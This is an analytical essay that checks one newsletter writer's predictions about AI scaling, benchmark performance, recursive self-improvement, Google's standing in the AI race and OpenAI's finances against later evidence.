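Romero and Epoch agreed that scaling continued, but disagreed about how long the slowdown in pre-training would last. Romero attributed it partly to permanent limits, while Epoch thought it was mostly because post-training was temporarily a better use of computing power. Epoch cites an estimate that labs could increase post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started with a hundredth of the computing power used for pre-training, it would catch up in eight months. After that, another tenfold increase would take as much computing power as a much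 larger base model. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computing power than GPT-4.5.

Chips were also scarce. According to Transformer, a pre-training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. You didn't expect a run that size before 2027. Epoch's explanation seems better supported, because it accounts for why OpenAI trained a smaller model when it did, which a general limit on data or on the transformer architecture does not.

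They also disagree about cost. Ten days after GPT-5's launch, The Algorithmic Bridge described it as a product meant above all to be cheap to run for 700 million weekly users. Epoch wasn't sure this mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a cheap one. Romero had been arguing since January that OpenAI was doing that.

### Large models as teachers

His January theory, that OpenAI kept GPT-5 in-house to train other models, rests on the cost of running a model. A lab trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. With 300 million weekly users, even an excellent model can cost more than it earns. The Algorithmic Bridge quoted an estimate by Epoch's Ege Erdil that existing hardware could run a model 50 times the size of GPT-4 for about $3,000 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words). Hardly any customer would pay that,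 but a lab might if the output improved its other products.

Erdil had also suggested making a small model strong by training it on far more data than is normally efficient. Romero dismissed this because the labs had run out of good data.

In August 2025 Romero said he had been right, except that the teacher was a different, unnamed model that OpenAI kept "in the shadows". That is a major exception, since the January essay was about GPT-5. Days later OpenAI released a GPT-5 that he guessed was smaller than GPT-4o. This leaves only two claims from his theory: that labs use large models to teach small ones, which he had already called common practice, and that OpenAI had a particular teacher model that no outsider could examine.

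If that teacher existed, it complicates Epoch's comparison. Epoch asks whether the computing power spent on a large model should count toward a smaller one that learns from it, and there is no agreed answer. Later evidence suggests a teacher doesn't have to be secret. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* (2026) cites a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" the smaller model Luna, and OpenAI sells both.

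### Testing the ceiling and the floor

After using GPT-5, Romero said it had "a higher floor of capabilities" but "hardly a higher ceiling", the reverse of what he had forecast. The model made things up less and misled users less, but OpenAI had not released the mathematical capabilities that had earned it a gold-medal score at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought OpenAI was now trying to attract people who had never used ChatGPT, particularly in India, and that they cared little about advanced math.

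Free users can get better AI without any model improving. By his figures, less than 1% of them used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5, and 7% did afterwards, largely because OpenAI's router had started choosing the model for them.

The best direct measure of the floor came out in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The researchers, from Google, kept a starting question only if it was simple, relatable and shocking for a leading model to miss, and if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then built families of four closely related questions from the ones they kept.

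The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do and what it did reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

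This supports Romero's view that impressive models still fail at easy things. It also shows how quickly small error rates add up. A model that gets each question wrong 3% of the time, at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. That matters more than a record on a math exam to someone who wants to automate a long chain of steps.

His claim was about change over time, but the exam tested models at only one point. The researchers also built each family around a question that some model had already failed, so the exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It does show that the floor varies widely between models, from 18.6% to 92.4% on the consistency measure, so it isn't a fixed property of the technology. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on vision than on text. That fits his prediction for 2025 that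 test-time compute would mainly help in areas like math and coding.

Scores on the puzzles he named have risen much faster than he expected. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles that a solver has never seen before. The winning score in its annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, earned that score offline on hidden puzzles, which makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation.

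The best models still scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, when Romero cited the test against talk of AGI in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

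The difference between those two scores matters for his argument. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics yet did badly at simple puzzle games. In one game, no leading model got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Part of its poor performance therefore came from a test setup that discarded its reasoning between moves.

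Everyday reasoning has improved too. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and common-sense problems, the human average is 83.7%, though that comes from only nine people. Its makers have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model tested. Romero's claim about the ARC puzzles was correct as a forecast about GPT-5, but it held as a rule about how AI improves for little more than a year.

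### From doubts about AGI to recursive self-improvement

Romero became more pessimistic about the pace of progress after GPT-5. He called the release an inflection point in the industry's "reckoning with the hard reality" of AGI. He asked how many chips AGI would need if models this flawed already needed millions. He repeated the computer scientist Grady Booch's suggestion that the labs might have the wrong architecture. In November 2025 he wrote that OpenAI seemed to be realizing that AGI was further off.

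His timing was unlucky. Willison, a developer who writes about language models, later called that month an inflection point because GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had suddenly made "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems" solvable.

By April 2026 Romero had completely reversed his view. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 two and a half months after Opus 4.6, and he attributed the faster pace to recursive self-improvement (RSI), which he said the frontier labs were "deep in", though "to an unknown degree". Frequent releases are weak evidence for this, since a lab under pressure from rivals can also release smaller updates more often.

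He made a fuller case in July, in his essay arguing that Google has chosen not to pursue RSI. He cited engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic who said they barely wrote code anymore. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was writing its own code. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of RSI by 2028 at 60%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, before joining Anthropic, had found that agents could make his code about 10% more efficient without his help.

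The case for RSI depends on whether agents can keep repeating gains as large as Karpathy's, and one successful round can't show that. If they find another 10% in every round, the gains compound indefinitely, but if each round yields half as much as the last, the total gain levels off at a little over 20%.

Romero also uses the term in two ways. In April he used it to mean that models were "playing a role" in building their successors, which was certainly happening. In July he used it to mean that model A makes a better model B, which makes a better model C, and he admitted that by that standard the labs still needed people for many things.

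Supervised help of this kind is far from a closed loop, because people still set the pace. If models did a quarter of a lab's research instantly, the other three quarters would take as long as before, and the whole would go only about a third faster. This estimate is rough, since models may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. To close the loop, models would have to choose the experiments, interpret them and decide what goes into the next model, all without human approval. They would still have to wait for chips, since labs run large numbers of experiments before committing to an expensive training run, according to Transformer.

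Anthropic is evidently taking the possibility seriously. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report that the company delayed training its next model over safety and self-improvement concerns and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. A delay costs a lab money and could let rivals overtake it, so it is more convincing than a newsletter's prediction. The delay is evidence of Anthropic's fears, but it doesn't prove that the self-improvement loop is about to close.

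### Did he expect too little?

Romero expected GPT-5 sooner than it arrived. He also predicted that models would surpass the best humans at math, coding and science during 2025, but at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad the entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved only five of the six problems.

He was too cautious about what came after 2025. He underestimated how soon models would solve the ARC puzzles, and he doubted AGI just as coding agents were taking off. In 2024 he joked that people would test o1 by asking it to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, and Kelly and colleagues already cite a computer-checked version of the more general hypothesis.

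## Which company is ahead, and whether OpenAI can pay its way

Romero has changed his verdict on Google several times, often soon after a new model came out. Between 2023 and 2026 he wrote that Google planned to crush OpenAI, was about to overtake it, was winning on every front, and had left the race. During those years he also argued that OpenAI could fail because it was spending far more than it earned.

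### Google, from "crush OpenAI" to winning everywhere

Romero was already hopeful about Google in July 2023, when he published *Google DeepMind’s Response to ChatGPT Could Be the Most Important AI Breakthrough* (2023), months before Google released Gemini, the model it was about. That September he followed it with *How Google Plans to Crush OpenAI Before 2023 Ends* (2023). The plan itself is paywalled, and the free text is mostly about why Google had fallen behind. Google had invented the transformer, but it kept models such as LaMDA and PaLM as research projects while OpenAI released its own to the public. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google. Romero suggested that the company was "a slow bureaucratic machine", or that it was afraid of damaging its main source of revenue.

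Google did not decisively beat its rivals in 2023. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that Gemini was matching ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks by December. But soon after Gemini's full release in early 2024, its image generator drew Vikings and Nazis as Black, an embarrassing failure that drew attention away from the good results.

*Google Is About to Overtake OpenAI* (Romero, 2024) followed at the end of January. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had reached second place on the voting leaderboard later known as LMArena, level with GPT-4. Romero was struck that Google had done this with Gemini Pro, before releasing the larger Gemini Ultra. His prediction was a reasonable inference from a single leaderboard, but by his own account Google needed more than a year to get ahead. Meanwhile, in July 2024, he called AlphaProof, which had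 helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the year's most important AI news.

In April 2025 he declared that Google was winning, in an essay at The Algorithmic Bridge that makes two quite different arguments.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the main benchmarks, and it was also fast, cheap and available for free. Romero cited a graph on which Google's models offered the best performance at almost every price. He thought that Google's video generator was far better than OpenAI's and that its research agent was twice as good.

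This argument became outdated within days, when OpenAI released o3. Google regained the lead with Gemini 3 that November, and Altman responded with a "code red", an eight-week order to concentrate on ChatGPT and its models. Kahn and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 put OpenAI back on top of many benchmarks in mid-December. Kahn (2026) reports in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that by June 2026 Google's best models often ranked outside the top five, behind some Chinese models.

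Romero also argues that Google has an advantage in what it owns besides its models. Seven of its products, including Search, YouTube, Android and Gmail, had at least two billion monthly users each, while ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Google could offer Gemini to all those people without paying to reach them. It also designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, made phones, and ran a cloud business that rented computing power to Anthropic. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power.

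These advantages have lasted much better. Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, made much the same case seven months later, and added that Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. But they also reported that Google's cloud was still third behind Amazon's and Microsoft's, that customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud, and that Gemini's app had 73 million downloads a month, compared with ChatGPT's 93 million.

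But Google owned nearly all of this in 2023, when Romero thought it was far behind, and still owned it in July 2026, when he thought it had dropped out, so these assets can't explain why his verdict changed. They are good evidence that Google can survive falling behind and try again, which OpenAI may not be able to do. The TPU deal also lets Google profit when Anthropic does well. However, none of this shows that Google is ahead at any given moment.

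### The November 2025 case against OpenAI

In November 2025, Romero still thought Google was winning, and he made this the first of his five reasons why OpenAI could fail. He argued that Google could keep prices low for as long as it liked, while ChatGPT was OpenAI's only source of revenue. He also said that Gemini's 650 million monthly users rivaled ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. This comparison makes Gemini look closer to ChatGPT than it was, because a monthly count includes many occasional users whom a weekly count misses.

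Besides Altman's candor, the essay relies on three sets of numbers.

The best known is the gap between OpenAI's $13 billion in revenue and its $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Both figures come from a question that Brad Gerstner, an OpenAI shareholder, asked when Altman appeared on his podcast. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Romero called the reply a tantrum and made it his fourth reason. Later figures suggest Gerstner's revenue figure was about right. Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier. That puts the earlier quarter's revenue at an annual rate of roughly $13 billion to $14 billion.

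Romero then asked how OpenAI could multiply its revenue by 100 to pay for its commitments. It wouldn't have to, because the $1.4 trillion would be spent over many years, while the $13 billion is revenue for one year. Spread over eight years, for example, the commitments would come to $175 billion a year, which is still about 13 times OpenAI's revenue at the time.

His second number is a quarterly loss of $12 billion, which he said Microsoft's earnings report had "revealed". OpenAI didn't publish its accounts, so analysts worked the figure out from Microsoft's. Microsoft used the equity method, so it recorded its share of OpenAI's profit or loss in its own results. Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter* describes the calculation made by an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. Microsoft attributed a $4.1 billion loss to OpenAI and owned 32.5% of the company during the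 quarter. Dividing the loss by that share gives $12.6 billion.

The Deep Dive's *Microsoft Filing Implies $11.5B Loss For OpenAI* gets a lower figure by dividing a $3.1 billion reduction in Microsoft's net income by a 27% stake. This method is weaker because Microsoft's stake only fell to 27% in the October restructuring, after the quarter had ended. But both calculations give losses of the same order, and both fit the $38.5 billion net loss for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron later reported, as cited in Rogelberg's (2026) *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*.

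Microsoft recorded a net gain of $5.9 billion on OpenAI over the nine months to March 2026, although OpenAI hadn't become profitable. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) explains that the gain came mostly from the restructuring, which changed the value of Microsoft's stake.

Romero's third set of numbers covers business customers. OpenAI's share of the enterprise market for language models had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic had reached 32% and Google 20%. The figures come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and match its press release, published in The National Law Review as *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Romero described Menlo only as "a VC firm". Dataconomy (2025) pointed out that Menlo is also a major investor in Anthropic, having led one of its funding rounds and joined another.

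The conflict of interest doesn't make the numbers in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) false, but they come from a survey of only about 150 technical leaders. If each of them named one supplier, a seven-point lead would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. OpenAI's decline from 50% is too large to dismiss as chance, though the result also depends on how Menlo chose its respondents. OpenAI's sales may still have grown as its share fell, because Menlo estimates that businesses' spending on these models more than doubled, from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025.

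Menlo's next report gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputed those figures because of Menlo's investment and said that more than a million business customers used its tools. Romero had expected Google to pass OpenAI in this market by 2026, but by Menlo's numbers Google was still six points behind at the end of 2025.

Romero argued more broadly that AI companies would make most of their money from businesses. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to sell "your employer $20000/month services", so losing those customers threatened its long-term survival. He seems to have been right about the market. But earlier in the essay he had ruled out Anthropic as OpenAI's best-prepared rival because it had "no first-mover advantage", and he then devoted his second reason to how Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

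### What OpenAI did next

Romero's fifth reason was that OpenAI was trying to do too many things at once. Its management soon agreed. During the December code red, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and, to a lesser extent, agents. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that Anthropic's gains with businesses were "a wake-up call" and canceled what she called "side quests". By July The Algorithmic Bridge was saying OpenAI had "fixed its main weakness".

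Romero doubted that OpenAI had done this for the revenue. He thought Altman had seen early signs of recursive self-improvement at Anthropic and didn't want to be left behind. That may be part of it, but Simo's explanation was about customers, and OpenAI's need for money was obvious. The company had started showing ads in ChatGPT in February, which Altman had once called a "last resort", according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

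The concentration on businesses seems to have paid off. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that business customers now provided more than half of it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, brings together the figures from several news reports and from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public:

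| | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.1 billion (adjusted) | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 15% |

Anthropic's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Still, Dina gives a growth rate for Anthropic that implies revenue of about $11.5 billion in the second quarter. In July, before these accounts came out, Romero wrote that the two companies were "essentially tied on revenue".

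OpenAI's margin improved between the two quarters even though its loss grew. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its loss by $0.8 billion, so its costs must have risen by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that continued, the margin would keep improving toward about −24% while the loss kept growing. To break even, OpenAI needs its revenue to grow by more dollars than its costs, which didn't happen in the third quarter.

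The adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. With that included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion. This figure is not the amount of cash it used, nor is it directly comparable to the $12 billion of a year earlier, which was a net loss.

OpenAI told investors that it had ended September with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at its latest pace. Landymore reports that this was $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. Even so, commitments of $175 billion a year would be 3.5 times that revenue, compared with 13 times when Romero was writing. Growth has closed much of the gap that worried him, but OpenAI can't yet cover its present costs, let alone future ones, so it still needs money from investors. In June 2026, it filed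 confidential papers for a stock market listing, without deciding on a date.

### The theory that Google withdrew

Google has no such problem, which is central to Romero's explanation in July 2026 of why it had fallen behind. Its May developer conference had been underwhelming, several well-known researchers had left, and its newest model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had what he called "an unacceptable score" on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Romero argued at The Algorithmic Bridge that Google had left the race on purpose.

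Romero reasoned that OpenAI and Anthropic were betting on coding agents that would automate AI research and lead to AGI. He thought Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saw this as at best a detour and at worst a dead end, and was betting on world models, AI models that represent and simulate how an environment behaves. The two startups needed AI to succeed soon to have a business, whereas Google's existing business could pay for years of research. The bet could make Google "the absolute leader or an irrelevant laggard". Romero called all this "informed speculation" and said Google would never confirm it.

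Turing Post's *Denouncing Bullshit*, an angry reply in another AI newsletter, argues that his evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Google had set up a special team to catch up on coding. Its co-founder, Sergey Brin, had told staff in a memo to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" in pursuit of AI that can improve itself. Google's chief executive had announced the company's largest training run ever, for Gemini 4. Google had also moved John Jumper to the coding effort. Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic within months.

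The same reply quotes an interview in which Hassabis did say that world models were "the thing I'm mostly spending my research time on". But he also listed agents among his research areas and described Gemini as a key component of an eventual AGI. Turing Post concluded that Google was behind, and divided between Hassabis, who wanted to do science, and the people who control the budget, who wanted to beat Anthropic.

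Kahn gave a more mundane explanation, based on current and former employees who told him that DeepMind was bureaucratic and averse to risk. Google had profits to protect and could perhaps get by with roughly matching its rivals, so it might be playing "not to lose". Noam Shazeer is thought to have made the same criticism before he first left Google. Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, but he had just left again, this time for OpenAI. Romero's 2023 essay had listed Shazeer among the departures, alongside remarks about bureaucracy. Since the problem goes back at least that far, explaining it doesn't require a new theory of intelligence.

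### AlphaEvolve

Romero's own May 2025 article, *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, is the evidence hardest to reconcile with his theory. It describes AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, as the start of recursive self-improvement.

AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms by trial and selection. Gemini models write candidate programs, with the fast Flash model supplying many ideas and the stronger Pro model supplying fewer but deeper ones (Google DeepMind, 2025). An automatic evaluator runs and scores each program. AlphaEvolve then feeds the best ones back to Gemini to change and combine, and the cycle repeats. People still have to define what counts as a good score, so the method only works on problems where a program can check the answer.

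Google had used AlphaEvolve for a year on its data centers, its chips and the training of Gemini. Romero thought the results were only "ok". AlphaEvolve had saved 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and beaten the best known solution in 20% of the open mathematical problems it attempted. At 1% a round, Google would need about 69 rounds to halve the training time. But Romero was excited that Gemini was helping to make the next Gemini cheaper to train.

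So the lab had already been using coding agents to improve AI, the approach it supposedly rejected, and he had celebrated it 14 months earlier. He could reply that Hassabis sees AlphaEvolve as a tool for science and doesn't expect it to lead to AGI. That is plausible, and Hassabis did mention AlphaEvolve under science in the interview. But the theory would then be about what Hassabis privately expects, a much smaller claim than that Google has left the race.

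### Withdrawal or a temporary lag

If Google had withdrawn from coding agents, it would have moved people and computing power away from them, and its results there would have kept slipping with each new model. If it was only late, it would have moved resources toward them and recovered with its next large model. When Romero published, Google's reassignments and its training run already pointed to a lag rather than a withdrawal. Results from its later models settled most of the question within four months.

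Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, after more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that it tied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the main index. Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, took first place. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) attributed this mostly to its performance in reasoning, knowledge and science, but Carbon also came second on the firm's index of coding agents, an area where Google "has historically underperformed".

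Gemini 4 Neon, which anyone could use, followed on November 18. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives it 59 points on coding, against 58 each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable. Each model was tested in its own company's coding tool, so the scores partly reflect the tool. Artificial Analysis lowered Carbon's coding score from 59 to 55 and Opus's from 62 to 58 between the two articles, so only scores from the same article are comparable. Still, Neon's one-point lead at about half the price shows that Google has not given up on coding agents.

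Google didn't stay first for long. By the time Neon came out, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of it on the main index.

Romero's theory was less accurate about whether rivals could catch up, which Google did in about three months. He had approvingly quoted a 2023 claim by Anthropic that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", and had written that those left out of this first stage were "out of the game".

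Although Google had income from its other business, it was also spending heavily to compete. It planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, and Turing Post reports that its free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public. Google can still afford this far more easily than OpenAI can.

We can't tell from Gemini 4 what Hassabis believes, and he may still be right that AGI needs world models. Romero doesn't appear to have publicly revised his theory since Gemini 4 came out. In July he warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to write Google off, but he expected its chance to come from a different kind of AI. Google instead came back with a better version of the kind its rivals were selling.
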